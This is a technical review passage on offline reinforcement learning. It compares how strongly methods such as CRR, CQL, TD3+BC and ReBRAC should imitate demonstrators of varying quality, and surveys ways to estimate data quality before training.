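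Blondé and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds for 500,000 updates or 12 hours, whichever came first. They mostly kept the settings each method's inventors recommended, so the comparison shows roughly what an engineer would get from published defaults without knowing the data's grade.

No method led on both expert and random data. Cloning did best on expert data and fell behind other methods as data quality dropped. BCQ was also strong on expert data and weak on random data. CRR was the most consistent and beat BCQ on 13 of the 15 datasets, but in a later comparison of eight methods, BCQ came first and CRR last on HalfCheetah's second-highest grade of data. SAC, which does not imitate the data, failed on every dataset. D4PG does not imitate the data either but uses a different kind of critic, and it did somewhat better, so the critic's design seems to matter even without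 imitation.

The methods also differed in how much their settings mattered. For BRAC, and to a lesser extent CQL, small changes in the coefficient that controls imitation caused large, irregular swings in return. AWR's temperature plays a similar role, since raising it evens out the weights on the recorded actions and brings the method closer to cloning. Blondé and colleagues raised it twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1, and neither value was clearly better. One possible reason is that they capped the weights at 20. At the lower temperature, every action that the critic scores more than 0.15 above the policy's average reaches the cap, so good and excellent actions get the same weight.

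### Adding imitation to a single method

These methods differ in many ways besides how strongly they imitate. For a more controlled test, Blondé and colleagues took CRR and added CQL's penalty to its critic. CRR trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\tau\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus the average value of the policy's own actions, and $\tau$ is the temperature. With $\tau = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7 and an action with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. The added penalty on the critic is

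$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{uniform}}\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big).$$

Minimising the penalty lowers the values of actions picked uniformly at random and raises the values of recorded ones. This increases optimality bias by giving the policy higher values for the demonstrator's actions than the rewards alone would.

The penalty raised returns on 3 of the 15 datasets and lowered them markedly on the other 12. The results grid has a row for each robot and columns running from expert to random data, and the three gains were in its top-left corner, which starts with HalfCheetah on expert data. Blondé and colleagues say CRR had been falling behind on these three datasets, and their example of such a dataset is HalfCheetah with the second-highest grade of data. If that dataset was one of the three, at most two of the gains were on expert data, so the penalty lowered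 the return on at least one of the three expert datasets.

The losses on random data may have a different cause from the rest. If a demonstrator picks actions uniformly at random, the two averages in the penalty are the same, so the penalty does not systematically favour the recorded actions. On two of the three random datasets, including HalfCheetah's, the critic scored recorded actions well below random ones. Blondé and colleagues call this nonsensical, but their measure compares each recorded action with the best of several random ones. If the recorded action is itself random, the best of ten others will score higher 91% of the time even under a perfect critic. The returns on those two datasets were particularly bad, possibly because the penalty disrupted the critic rather than because the learner imitated a bad demonstrator too closely.

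### Diluting expert data

Blondé and colleagues then mixed each robot's expert data with its random data, in steps of 10% from all expert to all random, and trained CRR with and without the penalty. The penalised version got worse much faster than plain CRR as the share of random data grew, although its return was still "fair" on every robot at 40% random data. The researchers recommend plain CRR whenever the data might be contaminated.

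A diluted dataset still contains the expert's actions. If the expert is optimal and supplies a share $p$ of the records, the optimal policy's states and actions appear at least $p$ times as often as in pure expert data, so the coverage coefficient $C^*$ is at most $1/p$. This bound is 1.67 at 40% random data and 10 at 90%. Diluted data suit CRR because it weights records by value and can pick out the expert's share. Medium data are harder because a partly trained agent may never have taken the best actions. A method that tolerates 40% random data may therefore still fail when the demonstrator is mediocre throughout.

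### Imitation inside the critic

The critic's target can also pull the policy toward the data. This target normally includes the value of an action chosen by the learner, but Blondé and colleagues tested replacing that action with the one the demonstrator took next. The critic then estimates the demonstrator's returns without evaluating untried actions, and the policy can still favour the better recorded actions. This matched or beat the usual target on 14 of the 15 datasets but did considerably worse on HalfCheetah's random data.

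They also tried the reverse, sampling several actions from the learner and using the one with the highest estimate. This was the worst choice on almost every dataset, as expected given extrapolation error. Staying close to the demonstrator did much less harm in the critic's target than in the penalty test, even on data of middling quality. The modular method they later proposed lets an engineer choose the two kinds of restraint separately.

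### Sweeping the coefficient

The tests so far switch a form of imitation on or off. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, instead varied its strength within one method, TD3+BC, which adds a squared-distance cloning term to an algorithm designed for online learning. They tried twelve settings with three random seeds each. As the coefficient rose, scores fell or stayed flat on high-quality data and improved on lower-quality data.

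Their coefficient, written $\lambda$ here, multiplies the critic:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ means less imitation, because the equivalent imitation weight is $1/\lambda$. TD3+BC's usual coefficient of 2.5 corresponds to an imitation weight of 0.4. The paper's prose describes the coefficient as multiplying the cloning term, which contradicts its equation. A reader who followed the prose would wrongly conclude that poor data call for more imitation.

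Interpreted according to the equation, the sweep and the tests on CRR both show that poor data favour weaker imitation. The flat curves also show that on some good datasets the strength of imitation hardly matters over the range tested. If the expert's actions are both common in the data and highly valued by the critic, the two terms of the objective favour the same actions.

### The best weights on each dataset

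Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) give more detail in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they tuned the imitation weights separately for each dataset. Their method, ReBRAC, is TD3+BC with larger networks, a more stable critic and an additional cloning penalty in the critic's target. They also tuned plain TD3+BC on the same data. In this table, a larger number always means closer copying. *Full-replay* data is everything an agent recorded over its whole training.

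| Robot and method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Full-replay | Medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ReBRAC | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, ReBRAC | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3+BC | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Walker2d, ReBRAC | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
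| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With ReBRAC, Hopper fits the rule that better data should be imitated more closely. Its best imitation weight rises from 0.001 on random data to 0.01 on medium data and 0.1 on expert data. Walker2d doesn't fit, since its best weights are 0.01 on random, 0.05 on medium and 0.01 on expert data. With TD3+BC, HalfCheetah fits the rule best, and Hopper doesn't fit because its largest weight is on random data.

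Some of these irregularities are probably noise. Tarasov and colleagues tried only four weights for ReBRAC on these robots (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and chose between them using four random seeds. On Hopper's random data, ReBRAC scored 8.1 with a weight of 0.001 and TD3+BC scored 8.5 with a weight of 0.4, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Both methods failed, so we can learn little from either weight. On Walker2d's expert data, ReBRAC scored 112.3, and several weights would have done about equally well if the curve of score against weight is as flat there as some of those in the sweep.

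The search can also produce a bad weight. In a version of the benchmark where the learner sees only camera images, Tarasov and colleagues chose weights using just two seeds. For a running robot with expert data, they chose 0.01, and ReBRAC scored 35.6, compared with 67.4 for plain cloning. A much larger weight would probably have done better, since the objective approaches cloning as the weight grows.

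Even so, the choice matters a good deal. Tarasov and colleagues calculated the score a user could expect from trying random settings in the simulator and keeping the best. On the running robots, TD3+BC averaged 49.8 with one random pick and 67.8 with the best of five. ReBRAC rose from 62.0 with one pick to 76.0 with twenty. IQL, an implicit method whose critic never scores actions outside the data, rose from 65.0 with one pick to 74.0 with more. An engineer with only one attempt would therefore have done best on average with IQL, although ReBRAC was better after tuning.

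### What besides quality moves the best weight

The first influence is the learning method itself. TD3+BC needed a larger weight than ReBRAC on 13 of the 18 datasets in the table and a smaller one on only 1. Its median weight was 0.1, against 0.01 for ReBRAC. The data were the same, so the demonstrator's quality can't explain the difference. ReBRAC may need less restraint because its critic is more accurate. The critic uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and helps prevent extreme values on unfamiliar actions. When Tarasov and colleagues removed it, the average score on the running robots dropped from 80.6 to 59.2. But the two methods also differ in several other ways, and TD3+BC had a wider range of weights to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's accuracy.

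Reward scale also changes the effect of a fixed imitation weight. If every reward is ten times larger, every value is too, and the weight has a tenth of its former influence. The scale of the values can vary with data quality. Asadulaev and colleagues estimated the average value of recorded actions at about 10 for Hopper's random data and 348 for its expert data. If differences in value between actions grow in proportion, a fixed weight would have about 33 times less influence on the expert data, the opposite of what the simple rule recommends.

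TD3+BC and ReBRAC reduce this problem by dividing the critic's values by their average size, but a constant bonus at each step can still change how strongly they imitate the data. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 12. After division by their average, they differ by 0.18. If a bonus adds 100 to both, that difference shrinks to 0.018, so the same imitation weight has ten times as much effect relative to the critic, even though the original values still differ by 2.

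The best imitation weight also depends on the task. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk from camera images, Tarasov and colleagues chose a weight of 1, the largest they tried, at all five grades of data. Plain cloning still beat ReBRAC at every grade except random, where no method learned anything useful. The critic's value estimates were probably too unreliable to be worth following, however poor the demonstrator.

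More diverse data often call for a lower imitation weight. For both Hopper and HalfCheetah, ReBRAC's best weight on full-replay data was a tenth of its best weight on expert data, and on Hopper it scored slightly higher with full-replay data (107.1 against 100.1). Full-replay data include an agent's early failures as well as its later successes, so the critic can learn which actions lead to poor results. But diversity doesn't always lower the best weight. Medium-replay data are also diverse, yet on all three robots ReBRAC's best weight was at least as high for them as for medium data. Medium-replay data come from a half-trained agent's replay buffer, which holds fewer records, and this may make the critic less accurate.

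The grades are an imperfect ranking of how useful the datasets are. In a study proposing a way to estimate data quality, Asadulaev and colleagues averaged the scores of seven offline methods on each D4RL dataset. On Hopper, the methods averaged 75.9 with medium-replay data and 62.2 with medium data, although the medium demonstrator earned more reward per step (3.1 against 2.4).

### How far the rule holds

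From the test on CRR, Blondé and colleagues concluded that increasing optimality bias is a good idea "if and only if" the demonstrator is at least close to optimal. Whether the "only if" holds depends on how much a method already imitates. CRR learns only from recorded actions, so the penalty added to a restraint that was already strong enough for most of the datasets. Adding imitation can help a method that has no such restraint. When Tarasov and colleagues removed ReBRAC's cloning penalty on the policy, its average score on the running robots fell from 80.6 to 22.8. Only 3 of the 18 datasets are purely expert, and even a fall to zero on all three would explain less than a third of that loss, so some imitation clearly helped with demonstrators who were far from optimal.

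The "if" part is also too strong, because the added penalty seems to have hurt on at least one expert dataset, and some good datasets in the TD3+BC sweep showed no benefit from closer copying. The results support a weaker rule. For a given robot and method, the best imitation weight tends to be higher when the demonstrator is better, but the exceptions are too large to choose the weight from the demonstrator's grade alone.

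It is unclear how well even this weaker rule applies to real data. The robots run in a simulator with frequent, informative rewards, and the demonstrators are mostly agents at different stages of training on those same rewards. A half-trained agent's clumsy behavior differs from that of a person who works slowly but carefully or makes the same mistake every time. Mixing in random actions is also a poor model of human error. Finding the best weights required running the trained policies in the simulator, which an engineer working offline can't do.

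Tarasov and colleagues included human demonstrations in four tasks for a simulated robot hand. On three of them, ReBRAC scored at most 0.2 with the human data, so the chosen imitation weights are uninformative. On the fourth, turning a pen to a target position, the best weight was 0.1 for the human demonstrations and 0.01 for data from a trained expert agent, although the expert data led to a much higher score (154 against 104). Closer copying may have helped with the human data because that dataset is far smaller and gave the critic less to learn from, rather than because the people were better at the task.

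## Estimating the quality of the data before training

The D4RL datasets are labelled by quality, and Tarasov and colleagues could test each imitation weight in a simulator. An engineer with neither a quality label nor a simulator must judge the demonstrator from the recorded data. The available methods depend mainly on whether that data includes rewards.

### The distribution of returns

With rewards, the cheapest check is to add them up for each recorded episode and look at how the totals spread. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made this into an indicator for companies choosing which of their datasets deserve a project. It compares the best recorded return with the average:

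$$\text{ERI} = \frac{\max R - \bar R}{\bar R}.$$

If the episodes' returns average 50 and the best is 100, the estimated return improvement (ERI) is 1. If the best is only 52, the ERI is 0.04. A high ERI means that the demonstrator sometimes did much better than usual, so a learner that favours the good episodes should beat the average. The ERI makes sense only when returns can't be negative, so Swazinna and colleagues first shift any negative returns upward. The size of this shift changes the result. For instance, adding 50 to every return in the first example halves the ERI.

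Their other indicator measures how much the demonstrator varied its actions. They fit a policy to the records that predicts an average action and a standard deviation for each state, then average the standard deviations. They also combine the two indicators, giving the return indicator twice the weight of the action indicator. To test all three, they took published results for offline algorithms on 28 datasets and calculated how far the algorithms had improved on each dataset's average return. The rank correlations with that improvement were:

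| Datasets | Best against average return | Variation in actions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from simulated running robots | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 16 from a simulated industrial plant | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Variation did badly on the plant because of five datasets from a deliberately bad controller. Random actions worked much better than that controller's own, so its datasets with more randomness had higher average returns and left less room for improvement. Without those five datasets, the correlation rises to 0.83.

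These indicators predict the room for improvement, not the demonstrator's skill. A dataset whose returns all lie between 48 and 52 has almost no visible room for improvement. The demonstrator may be an expert performing at the task's limit, or may be mediocre and consistently using a method that earns about 50 when a better one would earn 200. The records look the same in both cases, so an engineer can't conclude from a high average return that the demonstrator was optimal without knowing the maximum achievable return.

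The maximum return is sometimes known. For example, if the only reward is 1 for placing the nut, no policy can earn a higher return than an operator who always places it. When the maximum is unknown, the best recorded return is the only guide to it, but luck or an easy starting position can inflate that return. If every possible policy earns 100 or 0 with equal probability, the best recorded return will be about twice the average, even though no policy can improve on the demonstrator.

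### A critic fitted to the demonstrator

Another measure of quality is the average value, over the recorded steps, of a critic $Q^\beta$ whose target uses the demonstrator's own next action. Blondé and colleagues use such a target in one of their tests. Asadulaev and colleagues recommend this average over the average reward when rewards are rare, because the critic carries a late reward back to the steps that led to it. The average value still has no known maximum to compare it with.

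The advantage looks like a way around this problem, since it compares an action with the demonstrator's usual behaviour. Its average over the demonstrator's own actions, however, is zero by definition:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}\big[A^\beta(s,a)\big] = \mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q^\beta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q^\beta(s,a)\big] = 0.$$

The earlier demonstrator chose action A, worth 0.5, 90% of the time and action B, worth 0.8, 10% of the time. The average value is 0.53, so A has an advantage of −0.03 and B has an advantage of 0.27. The average advantage is therefore $0.9\times(-0.03)+0.1\times0.27=0$. It is also zero for an expert and for a beginner. In practice, the estimated average differs slightly from zero, but only because of fitting and sampling errors.

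The spread of the advantages is more useful than their average. B's 0.27 shows that this demonstrator sometimes did something clearly better than usual, and a learner could do it more often. A spread near zero can mean either that every recorded action was equally good or that the demonstrator never tried anything else.

A related measure compares the demonstrator with a policy that acts at random. By a standard identity, the difference in their returns is

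$$J(\pi_{\text{rand}}) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{rand}}}}\big[A^\beta(s,\pi_{\text{rand}}(s))\big].$$

The average covers the states that the random policy would visit, but the dataset contains the states that the demonstrator visited. A skilled demonstrator may have visited almost none of the states that random behaviour reaches. The critic must also score random actions, which brings back extrapolation error.

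### The Bellman–Wasserstein distance

Asadulaev and colleagues developed the comparison with random behaviour into a score they call the *Bellman–Wasserstein distance*. They compute it in four steps.

1. Fit the critic $Q^\beta$ to the demonstrator.
2. In each recorded state $s$, set the recorded action $a$ beside random actions $a'$.
3. Give each pair the cost $c = Q^\beta(s,a') - \lVert a'-a\rVert^2$, which is the critic's value for the random action minus the squared distance between the two actions.
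4. Find the way of pairing recorded with random actions that makes the average cost as low as possible. That lowest average is the score.

The last step is an *optimal transport* problem: finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Two small neural networks solve a smoothed version of it. The whole calculation takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

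The formula is simpler than it looks. A random action has the same critic value whichever recorded action it is paired with, so the pairing affects only the distances. Leaving out the smoothing, the score is

$$\text{BWD} = \mathbb E\big[Q^\beta(s,a')\big] - \max_{\text{pairings}}\mathbb E\,\lVert a'-a\rVert^2.$$

HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six motors each, with commands between −1 and 1, so two commands can differ by at most 24 in squared distance. The reported scores reach 1,186, so nearly all of a high score must come from the critic's values rather than the distance to random behaviour. This also explains why the paper treats a low score as a sign of distance from random behaviour in its derivation, but a high score as a sign of good data in its results. Distance does lower the score, but a good demonstrator spends its time in valuable states, where one random action reduces the return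 only slightly if the demonstrator then takes over again.

The reported numbers don't fit the printed formula exactly. On all 15 datasets, the score is higher than the critic's average value for the recorded actions. In the same table's comparison with a random policy, random actions have lower values than recorded ones on all 15. These results can't both be true of one critic under this formula, so the code or the critic used to compute the scores probably differs from the description.

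To see whether the score predicts anything, Asadulaev and colleagues compared it with an *oracle score*, the average result of seven offline methods trained on the same dataset. Their values for five D4RL datasets per robot give these correlations:

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Wasserstein distance | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average reward | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
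| Average critic value | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Difference from a random policy | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Average advantage | −0.08 | 0.83 | −0.73 |

The difference from a random policy should have a negative correlation, since random behaviour is worse relative to a better demonstrator. The average advantage gives erratic results, as expected, because its true value is zero. The new score ranks first on every robot, but it beats the plain average reward by at most 0.02, and five datasets are too few to establish a difference that small. Both measures also wrongly rank Hopper's medium data above its medium-replay data.

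Correlation within one robot doesn't help an engineer who has only one dataset. HalfCheetah's medium data score 469 and Hopper's expert data score 391, although their oracle scores are 45 and 100 respectively. The score also depends on how the engineer defines the reward. In a task that never ends early, adding a bonus of 1 at every step raises every value, and therefore the score, by 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, without changing behaviour. The score can therefore rank datasets that share a task and a reward, but no fixed score means "expert" across tasks and rewards.

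Distance from random behaviour is most misleading when the demonstrator is consistent but wrong. Kumar and colleagues' demonstrator, who walked to the wrong corner of the grid, was far from random, and so is an operator who always puts the nut on the wrong rod. The bad controller of the industrial plant was worse than random. The critic's term gives some protection, because such a demonstrator collects little reward. But the engineer will notice the low value only if there is a better dataset to compare it with, so a demonstrator who consistently collects 60% of the possible reward may look fine.

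### Training on false rewards

Another approach is to train with wrong rewards and see how well the resulting policy performs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline methods on D4RL data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, then evaluated the policies by the true reward. Any good performance must then come from the data and from the learner's tendency to stay near them.

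A pessimistic method avoids actions whose consequences the data don't show, and it looks many steps ahead to do so. It behaves like a learner that must stay within the recorded states and actions, and that uses the rewards only to choose among the policies that do. If all of those policies are good, a false reward can do little harm. Li and colleagues call data with this property *positively biased*.

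In Hopper, for example, the bias arises because an episode ends when the robot falls. The data therefore contain no states after a fall, and a learner has to keep the robot upright to remain among recorded states. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall, out of a possible 1,000, for ATAC, a provably pessimistic method.

| Hopper data | Demonstrator | Clone | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
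|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 457 | 541 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Random | 22 | 93 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |

For the false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps in which the robot fell, because otherwise falling would count as staying within the data. They did the same for the true-reward column. With the falls left in, ATAC lasted 808 steps on medium data but only 79 on random data, so removing them accounts for much of the apparent gain on random data. Hopper also rewards forward speed, so staying upright is only part of the task.

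They summarise the test in one number. Let $\hat J^*$ be an estimate of the best achievable return, and let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ be the true returns of the policies trained on false rewards. The estimated bias is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}.$$

If the best return is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst of the three policies earns 80 and 1.25 when it earns 20. With ATAC, the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d had an infinite bias because even the worst policy earned the estimated best return.

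A high value means that a pessimistic learner will do well even if the rewards are poor. It doesn't mean that the demonstrator was skilled, since Hopper's random data have a high value too, and a low value doesn't mean that the demonstrator was bad. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d contain many different ways of staying within the recorded data, and false rewards generally led to worse policies there than true ones. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, false rewards mostly led to policies no better than a cloned policy.

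The test's result also depends on the learning method. With false rewards on Walker2d, CQL failed almost completely while ATAC kept the robot upright, so a low value may show only that the method wasn't pessimistic enough. The test requires the true return of each trained policy. Li and colleagues measured these returns in the simulator, where they also tuned each method separately for each false reward. An engineer without a simulator would have to estimate the returns from the same data whose quality is in doubt.

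### Disagreement among demonstrators

Many datasets have no rewards but do identify the demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between demonstrators as evidence of skill. It assumes that they all draw on the same two sources of behaviour, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. Demonstrator $i$'s expertise $\alpha_i$ is the share of their recorded steps that come from the optimal source.

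Suppose Ann has an expertise of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, and each supplies the same number of steps. An optimal step then comes from Ann with probability 0.9, and a suboptimal one with probability 0.1. A classifier trained only to guess who acted will therefore separate good steps from bad ones, although nobody has labelled either. In general, if $f(s,a)$ is the probability that a step is optimal, and the demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, the classifier's prediction should be

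$$P(i\mid s,a) = \frac{\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)}{\sum_j \big[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\big]}.$$

This version assumes that optimal and suboptimal steps are equally common overall, as Pan and colleagues do. They start with random guesses for the $\alpha_i$ and train $f$ so that the formula predicts which person took each step. Then they reset each $\alpha_i$ to the share of person $i$'s steps where $f$ is above 0.5, and repeat both steps of the procedure.

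The formula gives the same predictions if $f$ becomes $1-f$ and every $\alpha_i$ becomes $1-\alpha_i$. The data therefore determine how the steps split into two groups, but not which group is the good one. An expert resolves this by checking the labels of five steps, and one step was enough in a separate test. The formula also fails if all the demonstrators are equally skilled, because the prediction is then the same for every step. The algorithm restarts whenever its estimates come out nearly equal, so in this case it would keep rejecting the correct answer.

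Pan and colleagues tested six artificial demonstrators on simulated robots. When the demonstrators' true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimates still put the demonstrators in the right order but were too high. On the four-legged Ant, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.25, and only 52% of the steps labelled optimal were optimal.

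A later stage of the method corrects most of these labels by letting the robot practise, which an offline learner can't do. That stage also requires the fraction of the data to treat as optimal, which Pan and colleagues set to the true average. On Ant in the low-expertise test, the final policy scored 5,932 with the true fraction of 0.1 and 1,757 with 0.2. The method's own estimates average about 0.2, so an engineer who relied on them would have lost most of the benefit.

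These tests also satisfied the method's main assumption by construction, since all six demonstrators were mixtures of the same two trained policies. Human demonstrators differ in style as well as skill. Two equally good operators who approach the nut from opposite sides are easy to tell apart, and the method could mistake that difference for a difference in expertise. Comparing demonstrators also cannot reveal a fault they all share.

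### The shape of the movement

When the data has no rewards or demonstrators' names, the movements may still indicate its quality. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) observe that inexperienced people steer a robot with tremors, pauses and corrections. They take the gripper's position over time, split it into frequencies with a Fourier transform and add up the power at all of them. A lower total is supposed to mean a smoother and better demonstration.

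They tested it on Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings, scoring worse operators 1, okay operators 2 and better operators 3. Discarding the half with the highest totals raised the average operator score in the nut task from 1.99 to 2.47, while a perfect ranking would have raised it to 2.67. The ranking took ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods. The gain was largest on recordings from 15 inexperienced people. When the task was moving a can, policies trained on all of these people's demonstrations succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 86% for policies trained on the selected half.

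The total probably doesn't measure smoothness, though. By Parseval's identity, the power summed over all frequencies depends only on the positions and their number. For positions $x_1,\dots,x_T$,

$$\sum_\Omega |X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2.$$

The total doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling a smooth movement into a zigzag leaves it unchanged. A demonstration that takes twice as long in the same part of the workspace gets about four times the total. The measure may work mainly because weak operators are slow, which fits Guo and colleagues' results on the nut task. Sojib and colleagues found that their measure did better than path length and jerkiness, but they report no comparison with duration.

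The method depends on worse demonstrations of the same task lasting longer. It will give a low score to a careful operator who works slowly and a high score to one who drops the nut after three seconds. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that smooth failures can pass the filter, since the measure ignores whether the task was completed. On the nut task with camera images, discarding half of Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings lowered the success rate from 87% to 85%. Discarding recordings by the operators' true grades also lowered it slightly when the policy was given exact positions, so removing weaker demonstrators doesn't always help.

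### Critiques in words

An expert's judgement can replace some of the guesswork in estimating data quality. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of expert demonstrations with a larger mixed set and attaches a short critique to every step. Each critique describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. A language model learns to produce these critiques from states and actions, and the policy then learns to choose actions that would receive the same critiques as the expert's actions.

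The critiques come from rules that the researchers wrote for each task, based on quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper. The method therefore assumes somebody already knows what a good action looks like. If the rules are wrong, the critiques will be wrong in the same way throughout the dataset.

Yang and colleagues also tested what happens without a clean expert set. They picked out sequences in which the rules approved several actions in a row and treated those sequences as expert data. In a task where a robot sweeps a block sideways, only 23% of the selected steps came from the true expert when they required two approvals in a row, compared with 84% when they required ten. A long run of good actions is much stronger evidence of expertise than a single one, since a poor demonstrator also makes good moves.

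Plain cloning on the selected steps succeeded in 53% of attempts when the expert set was at its lowest purity and 95% at its highest, when the set was nearly clean. Adding the critiques raised the first figure to 72% but lowered the second to 88%. On a second task, closing a box, the critiques helped at every level of purity.

Replacing the rules with a general-purpose model was less successful. On the box task, critiques from OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the rules about whether an action was good only 46% of the time. Policies trained on o4-mini's critiques succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 80% for the rules' critiques and 56% when the rules' critiques were shuffled at random. o4-mini dates from 2025 and much stronger models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. An engineer can run the same check by writing rules for a few clear cases and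 counting how often the model agrees.

### Quality and coverage

Most of these measures concern how well the demonstrator acted, but the right imitation weight also depends on how much information the records contain about other actions. Suppose action A succeeds 80% of the time and action B 40%, and there are four datasets of 100 records each.

| | Narrow records | Broad records |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled demonstrator | A 100 times, B never (average 0.80) | A 80 times, B 20 times (average 0.72) |
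| Poor demonstrator | A never, B 100 times (average 0.40) | A 20 times, B 80 times (average 0.48) |

With the poor but broad dataset, copying the demonstrator yields 0.48. The expected gap between the two success rates is nearly four times its standard error, so the learner can usually identify A and get 0.80 instead. Imitation should therefore be weak here.

Strong imitation is safer on the poor and narrow dataset, despite its lower average, because the records contain nothing about A and the critic's estimate for it could be anything. With only two actions, leaving B would happen to be right. With thousands of possible movements, the learner would probably pick one that the critic overrates. Strong imitation earns a disappointing 0.40, but that is the only result the data support. The remedy is to collect other data, because no imitation weight can supply the missing information.

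A rule that set imitation strength from quality alone would thus constrain the learner least where the critic has the least information. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ reflects both the demonstrator's quality and the variety of the records, but computing it requires knowing that A is best. The test with false rewards also combines the two properties. A learner trained on negated rewards would choose B on either broad dataset, and on the poor narrow dataset it has only B to copy. The estimated bias is $0.8/(0.8-0.4)=2$ in all three cases, so the test can't distinguish a skilled demonstrator with varied records from a poor one with narrow records.

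Variation in the demonstrator's actions distinguishes the two columns of this small example, but it is a weak guide in larger problems. Swazinna and colleagues point out that a demonstrator can explore a lot in the wrong places. Offline methods improved on the average return of the random data by a factor of almost 16 in HalfCheetah, but barely improved on it in Hopper. Swazinna and colleagues also measured how much of the possible range of states each dataset covered and found no relation between coverage and performance.

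### What an estimate can justify

It is easier to show that a demonstrator was poor than that it was good. If some recorded episodes reliably earn twice the average return from similar starting positions, the demonstrator could have done better, and the learner has better behavior to copy. This justifies trying a smaller imitation weight. Uniformly high returns don't by themselves justify a larger weight, because the maximum possible return may be much higher, but they do show that close copying will give a known and perhaps acceptable result.

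An engineer can't interpret a score of 400 without a reference. With records from a controller of known quality, on the same task and with the same reward, the engineer can rank the unknown dataset above or below the reference. But even a correct overall score doesn't show where the demonstrator made mistakes.

None of these studies gives a formula for converting a quality score into an imitation weight. Swazinna and colleagues suggest that a measure of exploration could help to tune how closely a policy follows the demonstrator, but they leave this to future work. For now, an engineer can use an estimate of data quality to choose which weights to try first and to judge whether the time would be better spent collecting more data.

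## Choosing between cloning, filtered cloning and offline reinforcement learning

The quality of the data also affects which kind of method an engineer should choose before setting an imitation weight. Plain cloning ignores rewards. *Filtered cloning* uses them only to decide which episodes to copy. *One-step improvement* fits a critic to the demonstrator and improves on the demonstrator's policy once. Full offline reinforcement learning keeps alternating between fitting the critic and improving the policy, so its critic comes to evaluate the improved policy instead of the demonstrator's. Each method relies more on estimated values than the one before and can depart further from the data.

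A common rule is to clone expert data and use offline reinforcement learning for all other data. Blondé and colleagues similarly advise raising optimality bias only for near-optimal demonstrators. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where the rule fails for expert data.

### Two guarantees

They assume that no episode's return exceeds 1, as in a task that pays 1 for success and nothing otherwise. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective length of the task, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $N$ the number of records. Leaving out logarithms, and with $\lesssim$ hiding constant factors, they proved that

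$$\text{loss of cloning} \;\lesssim\; \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N},$$

$$\text{loss of conservative offline RL} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}.$$

The conservative method subtracts an uncertainty penalty at every update, as Rashidinejad and colleagues' does, but the penalty is tighter. Both terms of its guarantee shrink as data accumulate. Cloning's first term doesn't contain $N$, because it reflects the demonstrator's own mistakes, and a clone with unlimited data copies those perfectly. The term vanishes only at $C^*=1$. (The sentence that introduces the theorem in the paper has this the wrong way round and ties the permanent error to $C^*=1$.)

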